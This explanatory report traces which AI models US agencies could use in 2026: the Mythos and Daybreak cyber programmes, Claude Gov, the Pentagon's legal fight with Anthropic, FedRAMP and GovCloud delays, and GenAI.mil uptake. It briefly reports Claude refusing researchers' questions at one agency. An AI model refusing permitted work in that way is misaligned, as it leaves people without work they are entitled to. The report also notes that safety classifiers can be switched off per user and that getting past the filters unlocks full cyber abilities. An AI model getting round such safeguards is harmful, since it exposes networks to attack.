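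Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had heard from the NSA's director that Mythos needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". The defence editor of *The Economist*, which had cited the remark, later wrote that a US official had told him Warner had misunderstood. The official said the work was a red-team exercise, in which authorised staff attack their own networks to find weaknesses, and that the red teams had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

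Neither account is first-hand, since Warner was repeating what the director told him and the correction came from an unnamed official through a journalist's post. They agree that NSA staff used the model against the government's own internal networks, but disagree about how badly those networks did. Neither account suggests that the NSA had a stronger Mythos than the companies in Glasswing. According to the official, the red teams got the model through the same programme as everyone else, which suggests it did not.

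A few trusted partners got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June, as Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reported. On 1 July Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, reported that Anthropic expected to reactivate both models for their respective users with the department's permission. The dates put the government both ahead of the private sector and behind it:

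| Date in 2026 | Who | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | First Glasswing partners | Mythos Preview | Axios |
| By 19 April | NSA, as one of about 40 organisations | Mythos Preview | Axios |
| 21 April | CISA | None | Axios |
| About 10 June | CISA | Full use of Mythos Preview | DiMolfetta |
| 12 June | All users | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 switched off | Moon |
| Later in June | Parts of the NSA | Mythos 5 withdrawn | Defense One |
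| 26 June | Certain trusted partners | Mythos 5 restored | Moon |
| By 1 December | Vetted public-sector cyber teams | Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud | unwire.hk |

The release in the last row came nearly eight months after the first announcement. Teams must pass Anthropic's vetting programme and meet further conditions before they can use Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud. GovCloud is the first place where approved users can apply Mythos to work covered by US arms export rules, which commercial customers elsewhere can't do. This gives approved users legal permission to use the model with a certain kind of data, but doesn't make the model any better.

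### Daybreak and the restricted functions of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's equivalent of Glasswing, Daybreak, gives selected organisations access to cyber tools. Its membership is harder to establish, and it is unclear which American agencies belong. CNBC's sources said in July that the White House has to approve Daybreak's partners, but that would not by itself give any agency access to the tools.

GPT-6 Astra has the most restricted tools. On 1 September Axios reported that OpenAI would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers because Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak.

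Both groups appear to have the same underlying model. Much of the difference is in the automated filters, called classifiers, that screen requests and answers. OpenAI can turn them off for a particular user without retraining the model, and it did so when UK AISI tested a version of Astra before its release. A public customer who asks Astra to write a working attack on a web server should get a refusal, while a tester without the filters may get the attack.

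The public and unfiltered versions of a model would presumably score much the same on a test of general reasoning or mathematics. On a hacking test, the public version might score close to zero because it declines the tasks, while the unfiltered version might solve most of them. A network defender would reasonably call the unfiltered version stronger. But it is better described as the same system with fewer restrictions than as a more advanced one, because a public user who found a way past the filters would have the same abilities.

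Daybreak-style access is also not limited to the US government. In July OpenAI listed cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Models adapted for the government

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American agencies that handle classified information. Anthropic says they refuse less often when given classified material and better understand intelligence and defence documents, languages and dialects that matter to national security, and cybersecurity data. A chatbot that declines to summarise documents marked Secret is useless to an intelligence analyst who reads them all day, though the refusal is sensible when the user may have stolen them.

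If Anthropic's description is right, the other changes are real but narrow differences in skill. Better Farsi or a firmer grasp of military abbreviations would help an analyst a good deal without making the model better at planning, programming or science. Anthropic published no benchmark scores with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how large the gains were or whether the changes made the models worse at other tasks. Anthropic's page *Claude for government* now lists the models as available for classified environments on AWS.

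Evidence from a later lawsuit suggests that Claude's restrictions still hindered some government work. Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary of the case, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic later resolved such problems, according to another law firm's account, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, so Anthropic may have been unable to switch off the model the way it switched off Mythos 5 in June.

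The military's versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok are harder to assess. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) calls the models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for staff, "government-tuned". When OpenAI announced its version in February 2026, it emphasised that data stays in the government's environment and isn't used to train its public models. The Pentagon promoted Grok partly for its access to live posts on the social network X, which the public Grok can also search. Both companies may have changed how readily their models answer military questions, since that would be the obvious thing to tune. Neither company has shown that its military version reasons better than its public one.

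In January 2025 OpenAI said that it would put o1, or another model in the same series, on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Scientists there and at two sister laboratories would share the model. Paying ChatGPT customers had already had o1 for eight weeks, so only the hosting was unusual. Running the model on the laboratory's own machine was presumably attractive because scientists could use it with data they could never send to a company's servers.

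A government could gain a lot from this kind of adaptation even if the underlying model were a year old. A physicist who can give a model restricted simulation results can use it in ways the public cannot, even if the public has a better model. A newer model is of little use to that physicist if the rules forbid putting the results into it.

### The Pentagon gives up Claude

In 2026 the Defense Department cut itself off from Anthropic's models over two contract terms. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. In September 2025 it insisted on the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal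 autonomous warfare. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI companies to accept its terms.

After the talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). In early March the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a step that Toropin (2026), writing for the Associated Press, called unprecedented. The government normally uses that label for suppliers that foreign adversaries might control.

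The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first, section 3252 of Title 10, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national-security system. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the Pentagon could not use that law against Anthropic. The court also found that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, and it issued a permanent injunction.

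The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which covers manipulation by "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this wording decided the second case. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation two to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without hostile intent if its product might fail the department when it is needed. The judges pointed to Claude's refusals at one agency and to Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable.

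Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA also requires malicious intent. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the majority has turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. The objection has some force, because most software suppliers limit how customers may use their products. The Pentagon's defenders can reply that few software products decline an instruction halfway through a task, and that a commander needs to know beforehand whether this one will.

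At the end of November 2026, the California injunction therefore still blocks the designation under Title 10, but the one under FASCSA remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). The Pentagon can therefore order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon contracts, though contractors do not have to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

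The department continued the move during the legal dispute. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that by 10 September it had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models. He said that soldiers using Maven, a military data system built by Palantir, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok far faster than both. Michael had publicly led the department's side of the dispute, so he had a strong motive to say so. His comparison may also favor ChatGPT because its versions were newer, if Maven was using an old version of Claude. But he made a fair point that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, since the leading AI company changes so often.

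The Pentagon's other suppliers also set limits. OpenAI said in July that its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Those limits sound close to the two that Anthropic refused to drop. The contracts might differ in detail, or the disagreement might have been over who decides when an operation violates the limits. The court's interest in Anthropic's objection to a particular operation fits the second explanation, but neither company has settled the matter in public. The department volunteers little about these terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported on military records that *The Intercept* had to sue to obtain.

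This kept department staff from using some of the best public models at work. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of tools more than its models, since staff could not build agents or connect the system to their email. The NSA was an exception, using Mythos in April while its parent department argued in court that Anthropic's products endangered national security.

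### Stronger, less restricted or earlier?

Mythos Preview is the best example of a US agency using a stronger model than the public could buy, because it gave the NSA a better tool for finding software flaws. But the company that supplied it was also supplying dozens of others, so in May an official using Mythos Preview had the same model as a security engineer at a Glasswing company. The NSA's lead over the public shrank about two months later, when Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, came out with the most dangerous cyber functions still restricted.

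Fewer restrictions are a longer-lasting privilege than early access. Claude Gov refuses fewer requests, and selected users of Astra can ask for things that the public version declines. These differences can continue for years after a model goes on general sale, because the public restrictions exist to prevent misuse, which is still a danger once the model is no longer new. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may widen the gap by making it riskier for a supplier to insist on limits that the Pentagon dislikes.

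None of these cases involves a company building a generally more capable model and reserving it for the government. A secret programme could exist without appearing in contracts, court filings or news reports, and the NSA would be a likely place for one. But the known cases make this somewhat less likely. When the NSA wanted the best available tool for finding flaws in April 2026, it used Anthropic's, even though the Defense Department, its parent department, was campaigning against the company.

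## How long does a public model take to reach government clouds?

Most of the 2026 models with published dates reached an American government cloud within three months of their public release, and one got there the same day. Approval for sensitive data can take much longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in AWS GovCloud for 204 days before Amazon announced the security approval that many agencies need. An agency's wait depends on who built the model, which cloud company hosts it and how sensitive the agency's data is.

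### The steps after a public release

Some agencies can skip the separate government cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* lists the FedRAMP status of each model in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models from many developers. One column covers Amazon's ordinary US data centres at the Moderate security level, and the other covers GovCloud at High. An agency team whose data needs only Moderate protection can use the same servers as a private firm.

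In early 2026, Sachin Subramanian, chief executive of the software company Sweetspot, compared the models available to defence contractors. Contractors who needed only Moderate could use GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 through Microsoft's commercial cloud. Contractors whose work fell under arms-export rules needed a government region, where Microsoft's newest models were GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. This is a vendor's summary, not an official list, but it suggests how much the type of data matters.

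For more sensitive data, the cloud company has to install the model again in its government regions. According to AWS, GovCloud's machines are physically and logically separate from the rest of Amazon's cloud, and US citizens operate them on US soil. The software that runs the model must also be available there. OpenAI's models on Bedrock use a newer engine called Mantle, which Amazon launched in GovCloud only in the months before GPT-5.4 arrived, according to its first GovCloud newsletter (AWS, 2026).

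FedRAMP comes next, and it used to be the slowest step for a company applying on its own. FedScoop's *Could a FedRAMP rehaul usher in the US government’s AI age?* described the process in the spring of 2025. A company first had to find an agency that wanted its product and would sponsor the application, which could take months or years. The agency paid for a review and assigned staff to it, while independent assessors audited the system against hundreds of security controls. If the agency was satisfied, it authorised the product for its own use and sent the file to the FedRAMP office, which checked that other agencies could rely on it. The process could cost anywhere from hundreds of thousands of dollars to millions. Reviewers checked only whether the system protected federal data, not whether a chatbot's answers were accurate.

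Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had completed this process by then. Officials at USAID, the foreign aid agency, had discussed sponsoring OpenAI, but the administration effectively closed the agency first. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, had complained that applications went into a "black box" and that it was unclear who was responsible for moving them along.

Both companies sold through clouds that already had FedRAMP authorisation. Under this arrangement, known as inheritance, the cloud company has already dealt with most of the controls, such as traffic encryption and access to the machines, so the developer doesn't have to. An agency that builds an application on GovCloud can likewise reuse Amazon's compliance documents when it prepares its own.

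A new model doesn't automatically have approval when it arrives in an authorised cloud. Bedrock had FedRAMP High authorisation from 1 August 2024 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock achieves FedRAMP High authorization*, 2024), and Amazon added Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Bedrock in GovCloud on 31 October (AWS, *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku models are now available*, 2024). But AWS didn't announce approval for that model until 23 May 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval*, 2025). FedRAMP authorises the service, but Amazon tracks the status of each model inside it and lists available and approved models on separate pages.

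An agency that must have FedRAMP High would presumably have to wait for the model's own approval or use it unapproved at its own risk. A bank or an engineering firm on GovCloud might not need to wait. Amazon recently started using "FedRAMP Class D" for the GovCloud level it used to call High, so the same status can appear under two names.

Military approval seems to add little time at Amazon. In May 2025 and June 2026, the company announced civilian approval (FedRAMP High) and military approval (Impact Levels 4 and 5) together. (Level 4 also covers sensitive unclassified data, but with weaker protections than level 5.) Amazon may have received the two approvals on different days, but no announcement shows a model that had civilian approval and still lacked military approval.

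Finally, each agency decides whether its own system may run. This may be the longest step for some teams, but agencies rarely publish the dates of these decisions, so outsiders usually can't tell how long it takes. The step involves enough paperwork that AWS (2026) suggested in August that GovCloud customers build a chat agent to help with it.

A few practical steps remain even after that. GovCloud had no way to accept Anthropic's licence for Claude Opus 4.8, so an administrator had to accept it in a linked commercial Amazon account, according to AWS (2026). A second administrator then enabled the model in GovCloud and gave each application permission to call it. This should take an afternoon if the agency knows who controls its commercial account.

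### Where the time goes

GPT-5.4 is the best-documented example, and government rules caused little of its delay. Microsoft's catalogue dates the model to 5 March 2026. Amazon began selling it to ordinary customers on 1 June (AWS, *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available*, 2026) and offered it in GovCloud two days later, on 3 June (AWS, 2026). FedRAMP High and military approval followed on 25 June (AWS, *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

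GPT-5.4 therefore took 112 days to go from release to approval. Amazon didn't put it on general sale even to private customers for the first 88 days, so government customers waited 24 days longer than they did. But a private firm could buy the model from OpenAI or Microsoft in March, while a government team whose data had to stay in GovCloud had to wait for Amazon.

Amazon advertised GovCloud's compliance in its 3 June announcement, 22 days before GPT-5.4 received its own FedRAMP approval. Anyone who read only that announcement might have thought the model was already cleared for sensitive federal work.

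The government region can even come first. According to AWS (2026), GovCloud was the first Amazon region where Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, offered GPT-5.4. This gave government developers a small head start over commercial customers, who could already use GPT-5.4 directly but not in Kiro.

Approval was much slower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released the model on 20 June 2024, and it reached GovCloud 133 days later. It got FedRAMP High 204 days after that, in May 2025, almost a year after its release. By then, Anthropic had released at least two newer Sonnets, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 22 October 2024, which the US AI Safety Institute tested before its release. The approval covers "v1", the older version, so GovCloud apparently got the old Sonnet nine days after the public got the new one.

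Peter Guerra of Oracle, which also sells cloud services to the government, told FedScoop that while one set of AI services waits for FedRAMP approval, Oracle adds new ones to its commercial cloud, and those then join the queue. A cloud company can therefore get approvals steadily and still never catch up.

A model can also reach government clouds with usage limits too low for large jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached GovCloud in November 2025, but Amazon didn't raise its default limits there to match the commercial regions until February 2026. The increase was 25-fold, to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock increases default quotas for Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 model* (2026). The earlier limit was about 200,000 tokens a minute, roughly one long book, for a customer's entire account. That would be enough for a pilot project, but an agency that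 wanted to process a large archive would have had to request a higher limit or wait three months.

Low limits suggest that Amazon had too few suitable chips in GovCloud, though Amazon didn't give that reason. The company has promised to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing infrastructure for US government customers, which would make sense if capacity was part of the problem.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's pair of open-weight models, took even longer. OpenAI published the weights in August 2025, so any agency with its own computers could have downloaded and run them that day. Amazon added the models to GovCloud on 29 April 2026, nearly nine months later, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), and their FedRAMP High approval took another 57 days. The weights were free and Amazon needed no further permission from OpenAI, so the delay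 must have come from Amazon's priorities, its engineering work or the approval process.

Customers who don't want to wait have a workaround. AWS has published three designs that let a system in GovCloud send requests to Bedrock in the ordinary regions. The system gets newer models, but its prompts leave the government region, so the agency has to check that its data rules allow this. Customers with the strictest rules wait longest for new models and are also the least likely to be able to use this workaround.

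### What FedRAMP 20x and the AI priority track changed

FedRAMP's managers began a redesign called 20x in spring 2025. Companies used to write long documents describing their security for people to read, but under 20x they supply evidence that software can check. The General Services Administration (GSA), the purchasing agency that runs FedRAMP, predicted that this would cut the process from months to a few weeks.

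In August 2025, GSA added a priority track for AI at the request of the government's chief information officers. It covered cloud services that give federal workers a conversational AI for routine, repeated use. A product had to be in demand within the government and be part of GSA's main purchasing programme, and its maker had to be able to meet the FedRAMP 20x requirements within two months of qualifying. GSA admitted that prioritising AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects.

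The track was designed for chat products such as ChatGPT Enterprise, which obtained Moderate authorisation in April 2026, about eight months after the track opened. This was faster than many traditional applications. The track's two-month target runs from the date a company qualifies, so the eight months don't prove that the track missed it.

The main benefit came after that authorisation, when OpenAI could reach agencies without relying on Microsoft's or Amazon's government regions. It could also add new models to an authorised product, as it says it did with GPT-5.6. A faster first review can therefore shorten the wait for every later model.

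The changes have had less obvious effects on models in government regions. The wait between listing and approval in GovCloud fell from 204 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22 days for GPT-5.4. The drop may be due to 20x, but Bedrock already had FedRAMP High before 20x existed, and Amazon didn't attribute the June 2026 approvals to it. Amazon may also have become better at the process, having taken several other models through it in between. Two models are too few to distinguish these explanations.

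### The dates, model by model

Amazon publishes dated announcements when a model arrives in GovCloud, so its record is the easiest to check. When the source is Amazon's fortnightly newsletter, though, the model could have arrived on any day in that fortnight. Microsoft's catalogue for Azure Government shows only that a model had arrived by a certain date.

| Model | Public release | Government cloud | Date listed | Days | Source |
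|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | AWS GovCloud | 31 October 2024 | 133 | AWS |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AWS GovCloud | 10 November 2025 | 42 | AWS |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | Azure Government | by 29 April 2026 | at most 167 | Microsoft |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 3 June 2026 | 90 | AWS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 16–30 June 2026 | 19 to 33 | AWS |
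| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 1–15 August 2026 | 8 to 22 | AWS |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 28 August 2026 | 16 | AWS |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 1 September 2026 | 0 | AWS |

GPT-5.6 falls between these figures. Its two smaller models took 46 days to reach GovCloud, and the full family took 62 days to reach Azure Government.

AWS (2025) made the Sonnet 4.5 announcement, and AWSInsider's *AWS Expands Reach of Latest Claude Sonnet 'Most Intelligent' AI Model* (2025) confirmed that Bedrock's commercial customers had had the model since September. The starting dates for the two Opus models are those of their commercial launches on Amazon's cloud, announced in May (AWS, 2026) and July (AWS, 2026). AWS (2026) didn't mention Grok 4.6's public release in its GovCloud announcement, but 9to5Mac reported it on 12 August.

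Fable 5.1 reached GovCloud on the day of its public release. Amazon must have installed the model there before the public could use it, since a company can't install and test a large model in a separate region in a few hours. Anthropic treats Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", its own label for models with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access. (The label is unrelated to the "covered frontier models" of the June executive order.) In its announcement, *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026), AWS said that a new set of safeguards "will let" eligible customers use such models while keeping data in a cloud environment they control. The future tense suggests that some customers with strict data rules couldn't use Fable 5.1 on the first day. Amazon also didn't announce any FedRAMP or military approval for the model that day.

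The dates also don't show that any agency used these models. The shortest waits are all for Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's models, and the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its classified work that same summer. A Pentagon team could have found Claude Opus 5 on Amazon's GovCloud list in August and still not been allowed to use it because of the legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

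Announcements also favour models that have reached government clouds, because companies don't announce that a model is still missing. Amazon began selling GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on 1 June, but two days later it added only GPT-5.4 to GovCloud. GovCloud customers got a model that was already one release old, and the 90-day figure doesn't include their wait for GPT-5.5. Averaging only the waits that have ended would make government clouds look faster than they are.

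Amazon made GPT-6 Astra generally available to commercial customers on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). AWS (2026) listed Grok 4.7, but not Astra, among the models that arrived in GovCloud in the second half of October. Astra could have arrived before or after that fortnight, so the omission doesn't show that GovCloud lacked it. Claude Sonnet 5 reached GovCloud in July, according to AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026). Amazon's announcements don't give a firm enough public release date for Sonnet 5 or Grok 4.7 to work out how long either took to reach GovCloud.

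Specialised cyber models reached GovCloud more slowly than the recent general models. On 11 August Amazon began offering Daybreak Red, which gives eligible customers access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. Amazon says OpenAI trained the model specifically for cybersecurity. The model reached one of the two GovCloud regions in the second half of October, 66 to 81 days later. Approved private customers could therefore use Amazon's copy for more than two months before government network defenders could use it inside GovCloud. This is a strange result for a defensive tool, though an agency may have got the model directly from OpenAI in the meantime.

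### The early dates for Microsoft and Google

Less is documented for 2024 outside Amazon. The fullest list of dates is *Frontier AI models reach government faster than ever*, a compilation on a personal website. Its dates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in GovCloud match Amazon's own announcements, which is some reason to take its other dates seriously. But its main claim, that the wait for FedRAMP approval fell from 17 months to under three, doesn't follow from its figures.

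According to the compilation, Microsoft first offered its OpenAI service in Azure Government on 6 February 2024, and the service obtained FedRAMP High on 12 August 2024. The compilation measures the wait for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from each model's public release to that same August date. The wait was 17 months for GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, and three months for GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024.

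This method gives a short wait for any model released shortly before the approval on 12 August 2024, even if the process hadn't improved. It also assumes that GPT-4o was in Azure Government by then, which the compilation doesn't establish. The GPT-4 figure is a better guide, but it reflects the wait for Microsoft's first AI service of this kind more than the wait for a model. If GPT-4 was part of the service on 6 February 2024, it reached Azure Government 329 days after its public release, and the remaining six months were the wait for approval.

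Google runs government customers on the same infrastructure as everyone else, not in a separate government cloud, so it can skip the second installation. According to the compilation, Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, got FedRAMP High in May 2024, but approval specific to Gemini came only in March 2025. That was about ten months after Gemini 1.5 Pro was released and three or four months after Gemini 2.0 Flash was. Again, both figures use the same approval date, so they differ only because the models were released at different times.

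A shared cloud also has a drawback. Subramanian wrote in early 2026 that Google offered none of Vertex AI's generative models under its arrangements for arms-export data. So a civilian agency might get a new Gemini model very quickly while an aerospace contractor handling that data could not use any Gemini model through Vertex AI. Both findings need to be checked against Google's own pages, and they are from different periods.

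### Microsoft's two catalogues

In spring 2026 Microsoft published separate lists of models for Azure Government and its commercial cloud. Copies of the two lists taken three days apart give the most direct comparison of what government and private customers could buy from a single company.

| | Azure Government, 29 April 2026 | Commercial Azure, 2 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest OpenAI model | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
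| Version date | 13 November 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
| Training data up to | September 2024 | December 2025 |
| Most text it can handle at once | 400,000 tokens | 1,050,000 tokens |
| Can operate a computer | Not listed | Listed |

GPT-5.1 reached Azure Government within 167 days of its release, and probably sooner, since the copy of 29 April shows only that it had arrived by then. If Subramanian was right that Azure Government had nothing newer than GPT-4.1 and o3-mini in early 2026, GPT-5.1 arrived in the first four months of that year.

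The commercial list had four newer series, numbered 5.2 to 5.5, or three without GPT-5.3, which Microsoft offered only as a coding model and a chat preview. GPT-5.5 was very new. Two weeks earlier, the newest commercial model would have been GPT-5.4, so the gap depends on the date of the comparison as well as on Microsoft's speed. Some commercial customers also had to request capacity before they could use GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.4 had been out since early March and was still missing from the government list.

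An official who wanted a letter rewritten would hardly have noticed the differences between the models. But GPT-5.1's training data ended 15 months before GPT-5.5's, so without a search tool it would have had no information about laws, companies or software that appeared in 2025. An agency that wanted an AI agent to fill in forms on an old computer system by clicking through the screens would have found that ability only in Microsoft's commercial list, not its government one.

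The government list was also much shorter. It had five models for generating text: GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3-mini and GPT-4o. It didn't include the original GPT-5 or o3, the full-size version of o3-mini. The commercial list also had models that generated images, audio and video.

Government customers could also lose old models earlier. Microsoft planned to retire the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from Azure Government on 31 March 2026, but let commercial customers on some plans keep it until 1 October. An agency that had tested its software on that version had six months less to move to another model, and fewer new models to choose from.

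On 15 June, the newest model on Microsoft's retirement schedule for Azure Government was still GPT-5.1, then 214 days old. Amazon, a newer OpenAI partner than Microsoft, had been offering GPT-5.4 in GovCloud for 12 days. An agency that used both clouds could have had GPT-5.4 in GovCloud while being three or four series behind the public in Azure Government.

The 62-day wait for GPT-5.6 in Azure Government may therefore understate how far behind its customers were, because it doesn't account for the age of the model they had until then. If Microsoft added no models between mid-June and 9 September, developers there were still using GPT-5.1, which was ten months old, the day before GPT-5.6 arrived. If it added GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 over the summer, they were less far behind.

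Microsoft sometimes offered newer models for classified work before unclassified government work. It put GPT-5.2 into its clouds for Secret and Top Secret work in January, but more than three months later, GPT-5.1 was still the newest model on the April list for unclassified work in Azure Government.

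## Which models do soldiers and civil servants have at work?

Google supplied the main AI chatbot for American military staff until 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its AI website for staff. ChatGPT launched there with a model that was nearly six months old. By then, staff at one civilian department had reportedly been using newer OpenAI models for about a month.

Little changes for most staff when a model becomes available in a government cloud, because only software developers work with it there directly. Everyone else needs a finished chat page or application, and permission to put their work into it.

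### From a cloud to a desk

The Pentagon's website is called GenAI.mil. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Gemini for Government, Google's product for public bodies, as Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced. (The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since an executive order in 2025, although only Congress can change its legal name.)

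The Pentagon signs a contract with a company before adding its model to GenAI.mil. It signed one with OpenAI in June 2025, worth up to $200 million, and similar ones with xAI, Google and Anthropic a few weeks later, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*. These contracts covered AI projects in general and did not by themselves give staff access to any model. The Pentagon added Gemini to the site about five months after Google's contract and ChatGPT 14 months after OpenAI's. Anthropic's dispute with the department kept Claude off the site.

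Next, the department needs somewhere secure to run the model. Work on a military version of ChatGPT began in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Staff would use it for "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but must still be protected by the government. A defence official told Nextgov that such information "cannot be on a commercial model", so the engineers built a separate environment. A former official who had done this kind of work called it "arduous". The team has to find enough computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask.

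The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment the model runs in, and the NSA looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out.

These steps can take as long as the earlier ones. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, and by 25 June Amazon's copy in GovCloud had approval for Impact Level 5, the level that GenAI.mil requires. The Pentagon's ChatGPT opened with a 5.4 model 67 days after that approval and 179 days after the public release. The Pentagon may not be using Amazon's copy, so the 67 days might not be the wait between approval and launch for the same copy. But approval of a copy in one government cloud clearly didn't give staff access to the model.

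An OpenAI official told a conference in June that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil in early July, as Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported. It arrived about eight weeks late, and neither the company nor the department has given a reason.

The last step is permission, and the Pentagon gave it quickly. By early February, five of the six military services had made GenAI.mil their main AI tool, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The Navy made it mandatory. The Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT, a chatbot its research laboratory had launched in June 2024, while the Army let staff keep the tools they already had. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing its own tool.

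A delay at GenAI.mil is more serious now than it would have been a year earlier, because the site's list of models largely determines what most military staff can use. When each service ran its own chatbot, a slow approval for one did not affect the others.

### How many people use it

The launch surprised many of its intended users. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and staff in at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. A message from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth resolved the doubt by telling every member of the department to log in and start using the site immediately.

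Many Department of War personnel have used GenAI.mil. The site had 500,000 users within a week and a million within a month, according to a Google executive cited in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The department counted 1.1 million users in February and more than 1.3 million in April. Growth had nearly stopped by the summer. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million users at the start of July, and on 31 August the department was still reporting "over 1.7 million unique users" out of more than 3 million personnel.

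Someone counted as a unique user may have logged in only once. The Department of War says that more than 1.6 million people sent "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. Even 90 million prompts would come to about 56 per person, or about two a week. Some people must use the site far more than that, so many of the 1.6 million probably tried it a few times and stopped.

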